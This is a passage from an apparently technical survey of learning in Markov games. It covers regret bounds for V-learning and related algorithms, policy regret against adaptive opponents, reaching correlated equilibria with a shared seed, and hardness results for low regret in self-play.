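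Q-OL's regret bound grows with $B$, the number of opponent actions, while V-OL's does not. For an average regret of $\varepsilon$, Q-OL needs on the order of $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and V-OL needs $H^6SA/\varepsilon^3$, so V-OL has the better bound when $B$ exceeds $H/\varepsilon$. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions for the learner and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, V-OL needs $10^{12}$ episodes, and Q-OL needs $10^{11}$ if the opponent also has 10 actions. Against nine opponents with 10 actions each, $B$ is $10^9$ and Q-OL needs $10^{19}$. V-OL also avoids solving a matrix game at every step. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, and Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, later showed that regret of order $\sqrt K$ is possible without seeing the opponent's actions, but their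 algorithms are not computationally efficient.

### Competing with the best fixed policy after all

Seeing the opponent's actions is not enough to guarantee low external regret. A learner that sees them can quickly solve the combination lock game of Tian and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues built other games in which the opponent's actions carry no useful information.

They start from a decision process with hidden states, in which the agent receives only observations, and simulate each of its steps with two steps of a Markov game. In the first, the learner acts and the next state records the action. In the second, the opponent draws the observation that the hidden process would have produced after this history, and the next state is the opponent's action. Seeing that action gives the learner no extra information, because the next state already reveals it. This construction turns a combination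 lock whose good and bad states produce identical observations into a game of constant size against a fixed opponent that uses memory. It also works for an opponent without memory that secretly picks one of $H$ Markov policies at random before each episode.

Liu and colleagues then let the learner see the opponent's full policy after each episode, meaning the probability of every action in every situation, not just the actions the opponent took. The table lists their bounds on external regret, omitting logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of different policies the opponent uses.

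| Opponent reveals | Learner competes with | Opponent's policies | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Markov policies | One fixed policy with memory | At least $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ |
| Actions | Markov policies | Random choice among $H$ Markov policies | At least $\min\{K, 2^H\}/H$ |
| Policies | Markov policies | Any | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$ |
| Policies | All policies | $N$ different ones | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK} + \sqrt{NSABH^3K} + NH\sqrt{K}$ |
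| Policies | All policies | Any deterministic Markov policies | At least $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ |

The algorithm in the third row runs exponential weights with each policy it competes with as one action. This was hopeless with bandit feedback, but a learner that knows the opponent's policy can use its estimate of the transition probabilities to estimate how each of its own policies would have done in that episode. It adds a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions and updates all the weights at once, so its regret depends on the number of policies only through the logarithm. A game with 100 states, 10 steps and 10 actions has $10^{1000}$ deterministic Markov policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 2,300. The regret from choosing among them is then about $480\sqrt K$, far less than the $10^5\sqrt K$ from learning the transitions if the opponent also has 10 actions. However, storing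 $10^{1000}$ weights is impossible.

Competing with policies that use memory is harder because there are doubly exponentially many of them. If the opponent uses only $N$ policies, the best policy in hindsight is a best response to some mixture of those $N$. The algorithm for the fourth row therefore keeps only best responses to a fine grid of mixtures, and rebuilds the list whenever the opponent shows a new policy or the number of visits to some state and pair of actions doubles. The bound grows more slowly than $K$ as long as $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

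The lower bound in the last row comes from a game with a single state and two actions per player. The learner earns 1 if its last action matches the opponent's, and the opponent plays at random, so every learner earns 1/2 per episode on average. With $H = 20$ and 1,000 episodes, almost every episode begins with a different sequence of 19 opponent actions. A policy chosen afterwards can use that sequence to identify the episode and play the matching last action, so it earns 1 in nearly every episode. The learner's regret is then about 500, even though the opponent's play has no pattern to learn. The result is therefore a better argument that policies with memory are an unreasonable benchmark than that such opponents are hard to play against.

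Liu and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep external regret below a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$ times $K^{1-c}$, for any constant $c > 0$, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent reveals its policies, which it picks at random from a small list of Markov policies that the learner knows. Liu and colleagues' positive results therefore show how many episodes are needed, but do not lead to practical algorithms.

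### Counting how the opponent would have reacted

External regret compares the learner's policies with alternatives while holding the opponent's policies fixed, which is misleading if the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose both players can cooperate or defect. The learner earns 0.6 per episode if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. The opponent copies the learner's policy from the previous episode. A learner that always defects earns 0.2 per episode after the first and has almost no external regret, since cooperating with a defector would have earned nothing. If it had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 0.6 per episode.

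Policy regret, which came from research on bandits, counts this reaction. Let $f_k$ be the rule that gives the opponent's policy in episode $k$ as a function of the learner's policies so far, including the current one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, define the policy regret in a Markov game as

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^{\pi,\, f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi)}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi^k,\, f_k(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^k)}(s_1) \right).$$

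In the example, the learner that always defects has a policy regret of about 0.4 per episode. A learner that always cooperates has no policy regret, but its external regret is 0.4 per episode, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 1.

Low policy regret requires restrictions on how the opponent reacts. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its policy in the first episode, so policy regret can grow in proportion to $K$. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of episodes but may change its rule over time, it can still imitate the hidden-state games, so the number of episodes needed is again exponential. Even an opponent with a fixed rule that looks only at the learner's current policy can force a regret of order $\min\{K, |\Pi|\}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available to the learner. Its reaction to one policy may reveal nothing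 about its reaction to another, so the learner has to try them all. Revealing the opponent's policy after each episode does not help, since the learner still does not know how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies agree at a state and step, the opponent's reaction at that state and step must be the same for both. When the learner uses deterministic policies, it then has only $HSA$ reactions to learn. For an opponent that reacts to the current policy, and whose actions the learner sees, their algorithm has a policy regret of order

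$$\sqrt{H^5SA^2BK} + H^3S^2AB.$$

If the opponent also remembers earlier episodes, its play still depends on the learner's old policy for a few episodes after each change. A second algorithm therefore changes its policy rarely. Its regret is still of order $\sqrt K$, but the bound also contains $1/\sqrt{d^\star}$, where $d^\star$ is the smallest positive probability with which any of the learner's policies reaches a state and action. Both algorithms search through all of the learner's policies, so neither is computationally efficient.

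The consistency assumption excludes the most obvious self-interested opponent, one that plays a best response to the learner's whole policy, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has good reason to be consistent. A best-responding opponent chooses its action at one step partly according to what the learner will do later in the episode, so it can react differently to two policies that agree at the current state. In a zero-sum game, this opponent always holds the learner to at most the value of the game. Policy regret is then the same as Nash-value regret, and Q-OL achieves order $\sqrt K$.

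Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, replaces consistency with smoothness and lets both players see only signals about the state. Smoothness means that a small change in the learner's policy, as it appears to the opponent, causes at most a proportionally small change in the opponent's reaction. The opponent's memory must still be bounded, and a few successive observations must be enough to distinguish different models of the game. The policy regret is then of order $\sqrt K$ for a fixed game and a fixed class of models. The bound includes $\sqrt{d_E}$, where $d_E$ measures how many times in a row a model that fitted all the earlier data can fail to fit new data. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_E K}$, which holds even if the learner sees the state and the opponent never reacts. The method fits models of the game and of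 the opponent by maximum likelihood and plays each policy for a long stretch of episodes, stopping early if the model behind the policy no longer fits the data. It uses no part of V-learning, whose update does not model how the opponent would react to a different policy.

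## V-learning with many players (2021)

The Nash V-learning update does not use the other player's actions, so any number of players can run it at the same time. In October 2021, three groups independently worked out what players learn this way when their interests are not directly opposed. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022), first posted that month, gave algorithms for the CCE and the CE. Mao and Başar's *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* reached the CCE with a different bandit algorithm. Jin and colleagues covered both equilibria and generalized the method to any adversarial bandit algorithm with low weighted regret. Their journal version appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in November 2024.

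Until then, the best algorithm for either equilibrium was a form of value iteration by Liu, Yu and colleagues. It needs on the order of $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is impractical with ten players.

### From a bandit to a reinforcement learning algorithm

In its basic form, V-learning is an algorithm for one player. At every state and step it keeps a value estimate, a visit count and a policy, and it updates the value estimate as Nash V-learning does, with the corrected cap. It then passes the action it took and the normalised loss

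$$\frac{H - r - V_{h+1}(s')}{H}$$

to the bandit algorithm for that state and step, which returns the policy for the next visit. The loss lies between 0 and 1 because the reward and the next value add up to at most $H$. One sentence in the paper by Jin and colleagues prints a plus sign before $V_{h+1}(s')$. The minus sign in their algorithm box is correct, since with a plus sign the bandit would learn to avoid actions that lead to valuable states.

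The analysis from 2020 was specific to exponential weights. Jin and colleagues replaced that part of it with a condition on the bandit. Let $\theta_i$ be the bandit's distribution over its $A$ actions in round $i$, and $\ell_i(a)$ the expected loss of action $a$ in that round. For every $t$ and $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bandit must satisfy

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i \sum_a \left(\theta_i(a) - \theta(a)\right) \ell_i(a) \ \le\ \xi(A, t, \log(1/\delta)),$$

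where $\alpha_t^i$ are the weights that the value estimate gives to past visits. The bandit sees only a noisy version of $\ell_i(a)$ for the action it took, because the other players' actions and the next state are random.

The bound $\xi$ must also not shrink as the number of actions grows, and the sum $\xi(A,1) + \dots + \xi(A,t)$ must have an upper bound $\Xi(A,t)$ that is concave in $t$. Because of this concavity, the total over $S$ states is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most $S\,\Xi(A, K/S)$ at each step.

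The bonus has to cover the bandit's regret, which is $H\xi$ on the original scale of the losses, and random noise of order $\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$. With such a bonus, the output policy after $K$ episodes has an error of at most order

$$\frac{H^2 S}{K}\,\Xi(A, K/S, \iota) + \sqrt{\frac{H^5 S\,\iota}{K}}$$

with high probability. One factor of $H$ in the first term restores the scale of the losses, and the other comes from adding up $H$ steps.

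For FTRL with an entropy penalty and the learning rate $\eta_t = \sqrt{H\ln A/(At)}$, Jin and colleagues proved that

$$\xi = 10\sqrt{\frac{HA\ln(A/\delta)}{t}}, \qquad \Xi = 20\sqrt{HAt\ln(A/\delta)}.$$

Substituting $\Xi$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{H^5SA\iota/K}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For a single player, optimistic Q-learning with the variance-based bonus needs fewer episodes by a factor of $H$, and the best value iteration methods need fewer by a factor of $H^2$.

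### Why ordinary low regret is not enough

A bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret may not satisfy the weighted condition. With $H = 10$, the latest 100 of 1,000 visits carry 68% of the weight. If all of the regret fell in those 100 visits, which a bound on ordinary regret allows, the weighted regret would be about seven times the plain average.

The weight of a past visit changes whenever a new visit arrives, but the ratios between the weights of past visits stay the same. For $H = 2$, the weights are in the ratio 1:3 after two visits, 1:3:6 after three and 1:3:6:10 after four. The bandit can therefore give each visit a fixed weight when it arrives, without knowing how many visits will follow.

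Mao and Başar used online mirror descent, which multiplies the current probability of each action by $e^{-\eta_t \hat\ell_t(a)}$ and rescales. This is the same as exponential weights when the learning rate is constant, but not when it shrinks, because FTRL applies the current rate to all past losses, while mirror descent keeps the rate from each loss's own round. An early loss can then push an action's probability so low that later, smaller updates take very long to raise it. Orabona and Pál had proved that plain mirror descent with a rate shrinking as $1/\sqrt t$ can have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

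The remedy is to mix the new policy with the uniform one after each update. The new policy gets the share

$$\lambda_t = \frac{t}{H+t}\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}},$$

which depends only on the number of visits so far. With $H = 10$, the uniform policy's share at the thousandth visit is about 1%.

### Why the number of players barely matters

In a game with $m$ players, each player runs V-learning independently. The adversarial guarantee holds when opponents change their play, whether there is one opponent or many. Player $j$ needs only the state, its own action and its own reward, and does not have to know that there are other players.

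V-learning does need rough estimates of $m$, $A$ and $K$, because the logarithmic factor $\iota$ in the bonus contains them. Overestimating them raises $\iota$ only slightly. With ten players, ten actions each, 100 states, 10 steps, $10^{10}$ episodes and a failure probability of 5%, $\iota$ is about 38. Overestimating the number of players a thousandfold raises it to about 44.

The size of the joint action set does not enter the bound because no player estimates a separate quantity for each joint action. Player $j$'s bandit compares its own $A_j$ actions against the actions the other players actually took, so its regret bound depends on $A_j$ alone. All players learn from the same episodes, and the proof tracks the player with the least accurate estimates, so the final bound contains the largest $A_j$. The number of players enters only through $\iota$, because the regret bounds of all $mHS$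 bandits must hold simultaneously. In the ten-player example, the factor in front of $1/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^8$ for V-learning and $10^{18}$ for the earlier value iteration.

General-sum games also require a change in the proof. In two-player zero-sum games, the first player's estimate gave an upper bound and the second player's gave a lower bound. In a general-sum game, no other player's estimate can provide the lower bound, and there is no single value to compare with because different equilibria can have different values. The proofs in all three papers therefore give each player its own lower estimate, which uses the same averages with the bonus subtracted. The players need not compute this estimate, since it does not affect how they act. The proofs need it to be a lower bound on the player's expected return under the output policy, which requires the players to coordinate when they execute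 that policy.

### One shared seed

Each player stores its own past policies, and after training the players execute the nested mixture used in the two-player case. Before play begins, they all receive the same random seed, which they use whenever they randomly pick an episode or a past visit.

1. Every player uses the seed to draw the same training episode $k$.
2. At each step, all players see the same state $s$. Their visit counts agree, since they were all present at every visit.
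3. The seed therefore makes them pick the same past visit, and $k$ becomes the episode of that visit for everyone.
4. Each player draws an action from its own policy in that episode, using private randomness.

The players communicate once, before the game starts. Training needs no communication at all.

The value estimates average the rewards that the players earned when they all used policies from the same episode. If one player used its policy from episode 50 and another its policy from episode 600, that combination may never have occurred in training, so the estimates would not bound how poorly the players could do.

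A coordination game with one state and one step shows the effect. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose both play A in the first half of training and B in the second. Bandit algorithms would rarely switch so abruptly, but the regret condition allows it, since each player earned 1 every time. The output policy picks an episode at random and then an earlier visit. For $H = 1$, this visit comes from the first half of training with probability 3/4.

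With a shared seed, the players always pick the same episode and each earns 1. With separate seeds, their choices agree with probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 5/8$. A player that always chose A would then earn 3/4, so the policy is 1/8 away from equilibrium. Longer training with the same pattern would not reduce this gap. If ten players all had to agree, they would do so with probability of about 6%.

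Correlation also helps players whose interests partly conflict. Mao and Başar use the game Hawk–Dove, in which two cautious players earn 4 each, an aggressive player earns 5 against a cautious one, who earns 1, and two aggressive players earn nothing. A shared random draw that gives probability 1/3 to each outcome with at least one cautious player is a CCE, and each player earns 10/3 on average. If each player instead chooses independently, being cautious with probability 2/3, both are aggressive one time in nine. Each then earns 28/9 on average and could gain 2/9 by always being aggressive.

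Mao and Başar remark that the seed plays the part of the trusted coordinator in the usual description of correlated equilibrium. Under the definitions, however, a deviating player does not use the common signal, whereas here every player holds the seed. In the cycle of matching pennies described earlier, no player has any regret, yet a player who remembered the outcome of the episode that the seed selects could work out the opponent's action and win every round. The guarantee therefore applies only to players who ignore the seed or use it only to follow the procedure.

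### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Low external regret leads to a CCE, which can prescribe poor actions. In the three-action game from the beginning, a player who follows the shared draw has no external regret, but would gain 1/12 per round by playing A whenever their drawn action is C.

Swap regret measures this kind of loss. With $\psi$ ranging over all maps from actions to actions, the weighted version is

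$$\max_{\psi} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i \sum_a \theta_i(a)\left(\ell_i(a) - \ell_i(\psi(a))\right).$$

If $\psi$ sends every action to the same one, the expression is external regret, so low swap regret is the stronger requirement.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a low-swap-regret algorithm out of ordinary ones. The learner runs $A$ copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each action. Copy $b$ proposes a distribution $q(\cdot \mid b)$, and the learner plays the distribution $\theta$ that solves

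$$\theta(a) = \sum_b \theta(b)\, q(a \mid b) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

With two actions and the proposals (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the solution is $\theta = (2/3, 1/3)$. Drawing an action from $\theta$ is then equivalent to drawing a copy $b$ from $\theta$ and drawing the action from that copy's proposal.

Each copy receives a share $\theta(b)$ of the loss, so in this example a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.4 for the first copy and 0.2 for the second. The learner's expected loss equals the sum of the copies' losses, and for any map $\psi$,

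$$\sum_a \theta(a)\left(\ell(a) - \ell(\psi(a))\right) = \sum_b \theta(b) \left( \sum_a q(a \mid b)\,\ell(a) - \ell(\psi(b)) \right).$$

The term for $b$ on the right is the regret of copy $b$ against always playing $\psi(b)$. If every copy has low external regret, the learner has low swap regret.

Jin and colleagues adapted this construction to the weights $\alpha_t^i$, using copies of FTRL, and obtained a weighted swap regret of at most $10A\sqrt{H\ln(A^2/\delta)/t}$. This is about $\sqrt A$ times the external regret bound. The FTRL analysis includes a term for moving away from the uniform starting policy, and here that term arises once for each of the $A$ copies.

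When every player in V-learning uses such a bandit, the output policy with the shared seed is an approximate CE. A player told to play $b$ at some state does not know which past visit the seed has picked, so if it deviates, it must use the same replacement for $b$ whichever visit that was. The seed picks visit $i$ with probability $\alpha_t^i$, which is also that visit's weight in the regret, so the player can gain at most the bandit's weighted swap regret at that state. The bonus now covers this amount, and each value estimate is an upper bound on what the player could earn with any strategy modification. The rest of the proof is the same as for the CCE.

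In Song and colleagues' swap-regret bandit, by contrast, the learner does draw a copy $b$ and then an action from its proposal, and it updates only that copy with the loss. In the versions for ordinary regret, a copy computes its next proposal right after its update. With weights, the proposal depends on the weight of the visit at which the learner will use it, and that visit is not known in advance. All copies therefore compute new proposals at every visit, and the learner discards those of the copies it does not draw.

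### The bounds of 2021

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon^2$ for 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, with 10 players in the general-sum rows.

| Goal | Source | Episodes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum | Jin and colleagues | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| CCE | Jin and colleagues, Song and colleagues | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
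| CCE | Mao and Başar | $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| CE | Jin and colleagues | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| CE | Song and colleagues | $H^6SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Lower bound for all of these | | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ |

The lower bound comes from a game in which every player but one has a single action. The remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process and must play optimally in any equilibrium, so known lower bounds for a single learner also apply to learning equilibria. V-learning matches this bound in $S$, and for Nash equilibria and the CCE also in $A$. Its upper bound for the CE has an extra factor of $A$, and this lower bound does not show whether that factor is necessary.

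Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ in the gap to the incremental update that V-learning shares with Q-learning. Its learning rate bases each estimate mainly on recent visits, which makes the estimate noisier. The second factor arises because the regret bound allows every loss to vary over its whole range, up to $H$. In Q-learning, a bonus based on observed variances removes this factor, and Jin and colleagues expect that regret bounds that shrink when the losses are small could do the same for V-learning.

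The third factor in Mao and Başar's bound comes from their learning rate, $\sqrt{\ln A/(At)}$, which does not account for the extra weight on recent visits. Nash V-learning used the same learning rate in 2020 and had the same $H^6$. Song and colleagues avoided this factor for the CCE by using V-OL's learning rate. For the CE, their bonus is of order $H^2A\sqrt{\iota/t}$, and Jin and colleagues' bonus is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Song and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two swap-regret algorithms.

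### Nash equilibria with many players

V-learning cannot reach a Nash equilibrium of a general game in this way, and Song and colleagues explain that the number of samples needed is enough to rule it out. They rely on a theorem by Aviad Rubinstein about games with one state, one step and two actions per player, in which the learner may query the exact payoffs of any joint action. For some constant error, every algorithm that succeeds on all such games with a very small probability of failure needs a number of queries exponential in $m$. By contrast, the CE and CCE bounds above grow only logarithmically with $m$.

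Song and colleagues also studied Markov potential games, a class in which many players can learn a Nash equilibrium. These games have a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, and whenever one player alone changes its policy, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. Games in which all players receive the same reward are an example.

Their algorithm for these games, Nash-CA, uses a single-agent learning method instead of adversarial bandits. Each player in turn learns a near-optimal reply while the others keep their policies fixed. The player with the largest estimated gain then switches to its new policy, provided that the gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. After allowing for estimation error, every switch raises $\Phi$ by at least $\varepsilon/4$. Since $\Phi$ has a range $\Phi_{\max}$ of at most $mH$, there can be at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ switches. When no player's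 estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the current policies are an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium.

The leading term of the sample bound is $\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. In the ten-player example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is at most $10^{12}$, compared with $10^{10}$ for a CCE from V-learning. The players also have to take turns, so the training must follow a schedule.

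### Storing the output policy

To execute the nested mixture, player $j$ needs its policies from every episode, which Jin and colleagues count as $HSKA_j$ numbers. Each episode changes only $H$ of the policies, one at each step, so storing only the changes takes $HKA_j$ numbers. A table with the probability of every joint action at each state and step would instead have $HS\prod_j A_j$ entries.

Whether V-learning stores less than the joint table depends on the number of players. With ten players and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound gives $K = 10^{10}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ten players then store $10^{13}$ numbers in total, as many as the joint table. An eleventh player would make the table ten times larger but add only 10% to V-learning's storage.

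For two opposed players, the nested mixture is wasteful, because a Markov policy for one player needs only $HSA_j$ numbers. In the example that is 10,000, while the changes over all episodes come to $10^{12}$. Jin and colleagues found a variant, monotonic V-learning, that returns such a policy with the same sample bound. It changes a single line of the algorithm:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{H+1-h,\ \tilde V_h(s),\ V_h(s)\right\},$$

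where $\tilde V_h(s)$ is the running average before the cap. The estimate can now fall but never rise.

Each player's output policy at a state is a weighted average of its past policies there, which earlier seemed impossible. In the example against simple averaging, a state's value moved both up and down. If the estimates only fall, the final estimate for the next state is the lowest. An opponent whose averaged policy keeps player 1's value at or below that final estimate therefore also keeps it below the higher estimates used in earlier updates, so the upper bound still holds after averaging.

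Player 1's estimate for a state is an upper bound on what player 1 can earn against player 2's policies averaged up to the visit where the estimate last fell. Player 2 has to stop its average at that visit, so it needs to know the visit number, and player 1 needs to know the same about player 2's estimate. After training, the players tell each other these numbers, one for each state and step, or 1,000 in each direction in the example. They must keep their past policies until then, unless they tell each other during training whenever an estimate falls, so that the other player can save its running average at that moment.

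The method depends on the fact that all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so an estimate that has fallen never needs to rise. In a general-sum game, the players may spend a long time near an equilibrium worth 1 to player 1 and then move to another worth 2. An estimate that had fallen close to 1 could not rise, although player 1 could now receive 2.

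## Why the players' own play carries no regret guarantee (from 2022)

V-learning's players need a shared seed because their equilibrium is a mixture they assemble after training. They wouldn't need one if each player's regret during training grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The episodes played would then form an approximate CCE, and the players could simply keep learning. Exponential weights achieves this slower regret growth in matrix games, but the V-learning papers of 2021 left open whether the same holds in Markov games.

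The parity game and the combination lock do not show that low regret is hard to achieve in self-play, because their opponents choose actions that make learning hard. In self-play, each player only has to do well against others who run the same algorithm. Foster and colleagues proved in 2023 that this easier task is still intractable in general-sum games.

### Three impossibility results

Players without a seed randomise independently, so if they all had low regret over $K$ episodes, their play would form an approximate CCE that mixes only $K$ product policies. Foster and colleagues call such a CCE sparse and proved that sparse CCEs are hard to find by any method, even one that controls all players at once. Players who learn separately therefore cannot find them efficiently.

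Consider games between two players who use Markov policies, with rewards scaled so that an episode's total lies between $-1$ and 1. Let $n$ be the largest of the number of states, the number of steps, the number of actions per player, and the number of bits needed to write down any reward or probability. For any constant $C > 4$, no polynomial-time algorithm that is given the full description of such a game can always return $n^C$ product Markov policies under which each player's average regret is at most $n^{-1/C}$, unless PPAD equals P (that is, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm).

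With three players, the result also covers policies with memory, if a polynomial-size circuit can compute them. This requires the slightly stronger assumption that PPAD is not contained in RP. RP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with probability at least 2/3, reporting failure otherwise.

If the algorithm does not know the game, hardness can be proved without a complexity assumption. Even if the algorithm can query any step, state and joint action for the exact rewards and transition probabilities, in games with $m+1$ players and $n \le 2m^6$ it needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries to find a sequence of fewer than $e^{cm}$ product policies with average regret below a constant divided by $m$. An episode gives at most as much information as $H$ queries, so the number of episodes must also be exponential in $m$. In a matrix game, by contrast, a player's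 regret bound under bandit feedback does not depend on $m$.

V-learning runs in polynomial time and plays product Markov policies during training, so the two-player result applies to it. Unless PPAD equals P, its training play cannot have low regret in every game.

### From low regret to a Nash equilibrium

The proof shows that a low-regret algorithm could find Nash equilibria of any two-player matrix game. It starts with a matrix game with $n$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1.

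1. Build a Markov game with about $n$ steps in which the players play the matrix game at every odd step, always in the same state, with payoffs divided by $H$.
2. Let the state at the next, even step record both actions. Nothing else happens at even steps, and play then returns to the main state. The game has $n^2+1$ states, and both players see all past actions.
3. Run the supposed algorithm on this Markov game to get $K$ product Markov policies with low regret.
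4. For each policy and each odd step, check whether the two players' mixed strategies are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. There are $KH/2$ pairs, and checking one only takes computing each player's best reply.

In at least one episode, there must be an odd step at which neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon_0$ in the matrix game by playing a best reply. Suppose there were no such step. A player who deviates from the mixture does not know which of the $K$ episodes the mixture has drawn, but can infer it from the opponent's actions. If the opponent plays heads with probability 0.9 throughout half of the episodes and 0.1 throughout the other half, then after three heads in a row the odds are $0.9^3 : 0.1^3$, or 729 to 1, that the drawn episode is from the first half.

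In general, the deviating player weights each episode by the probability that that episode's policy gave to the opponent's actions so far. The player then predicts the opponent's next action with the weighted average of the episodes' policies and plays a best reply to that prediction. This weighting is Bayes' rule, and it is also exponential weights with the $K$ episodes as actions and the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss. Vladimir Vovk introduced the method in 1990 as the aggregating algorithm.

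Its regret is at most $\ln K$. As a result, the expected distances between the predicted and true action probabilities, added up over the $H/2$ odd steps, come to at most $\sqrt{(H/2)\ln K}$. An error in the prediction costs the player at most twice its size in payoff. The two players' gains from deviating therefore add up to at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon_0}{2} - 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{H}}.$$

If $H \ge 256 \ln K/\varepsilon_0^2$, this is at least $\varepsilon_0/4$, so one player gains at least $\varepsilon_0/8$. That is impossible if the mixture is an approximate CCE with error below $\varepsilon_0/8$, so some pair of strategies must be an approximate Nash equilibrium.

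The argument works only if the mixture has few components, because the deviating player has to identify the episode early enough to profit from it. It also requires the players to randomise independently. If their actions at a step were correlated, a step where nobody could gain by deviating would yield only a CCE of the matrix game, which is easy to compute.

Because the constants are large, a game with $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and a million episodes must have at least about 354,000 steps before the bound applies. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the game, and it does not rule out low regret in games with few steps. The argument also does not apply to zero-sum games, where Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

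### A third player who cannot be punished

If the policies have memory, the other player can notice a deviation and punish it in later steps, so the deviation in the proof may no longer benefit the player who makes it. Such threats support many additional Nash equilibria in repeated games, a result known as the folk theorem.

Foster and colleagues get around this with a construction that Christian Borgs and colleagues published in 2008, which adds a third player called the kibitzer, a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. At each step the kibitzer names one of the other two players and an action for that player. The kibitzer receives what the named player would have gained by switching to that action, and the named player loses the same amount. The remaining player gets nothing.

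The other two players cannot punish the kibitzer, because it can avoid losing on average by recommending a best reply to whatever mixed strategies they use. They can also avoid losing on average by playing best replies. Since the three rewards always add up to zero, the kibitzer can earn almost nothing at an approximate CCE, even if it infers the episode and gives the best possible advice. So at some steps no advice earns the kibitzer much, and the strategies it predicts for the other two players are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.

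To find one, an algorithm draws one of the $K$ policies at random and simulates an episode with a kibitzer who deviates in this way. It stops when the best advice gives little gain. This succeeds with probability at least 1/3, and repeating the simulation makes failure unlikely. Because the algorithm is randomized, the theorem assumes that PPAD is not contained in RP.

The same construction with $m$ players and a kibitzer gives the query bound. Answering one query about the Markov game takes at most two payoff queries in the matrix game, so Rubinstein's payoff-query theorem carries over.

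Foster and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard for two players whose policies have memory. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 that threats make it easy to compute a Nash equilibrium of a repeated two-player game, so a proof of hardness cannot use a simple repeated game.

### Why V-learning's output policy escapes

V-learning's output policy is also an approximate CCE and a mixture of product policies, and the players can compute it efficiently. It does not contradict the theorems because it has up to $K^{KHS+1}$ components, far too many for the theorems to apply. The term $\ln K$ in the proof then becomes $(KHS+1)\ln K$, which is always larger than $H$. For 1,000 episodes, two steps and two states, this term is about 27,600, and the proof would subtract 470 from a gain that cannot exceed 1.

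Foster and colleagues compare the number of components in V-learning's mixture with their lower bound, under which any mixture an efficient algorithm finds must have exponentially many components in the size of the game. If $1/\varepsilon$ is polynomial in that size, V-learning's number matches the bound up to a polynomial in the exponent.

Players can easily achieve low regret if they may use a shared random seed during play. They can train with V-learning for $K^{2/3}$ of the $K$ episodes, then follow its output policy for the rest, with a new seed each episode. Training adds at most $HK^{2/3}$ regret. For a fixed game, the output policy has an error of order $K^{-1/3}$, so the remaining episodes also add regret of order $K^{2/3}$. Any algorithm that finds an equilibrium can be used this way, so Foster and colleagues consider shared randomness too strong an assumption for a separate theory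 of low-regret learning.

### Low regret against policies without memory

The deviation in the hardness proof relies on memory. If regret compares a player only with Markov policies, low regret in self-play is possible, as Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, had already shown. In their first setting, each player learns the exact expected loss of all its own actions in every state after each episode. If all players run the algorithm, each one's swap regret is of order

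$$m H^3 \sqrt{S}\, A^2 K^{3/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The replacement rule in this swap regret may depend on the state and the action, but not on earlier events in the episode.

The method is a form of policy optimisation, with one bandit per state and each episode weighted by the comparison policy's chance of reaching that state. In a Markov game, the learner does not know these weights, and they change with the other players' policies. If those policies change slowly, however, so do the weights.

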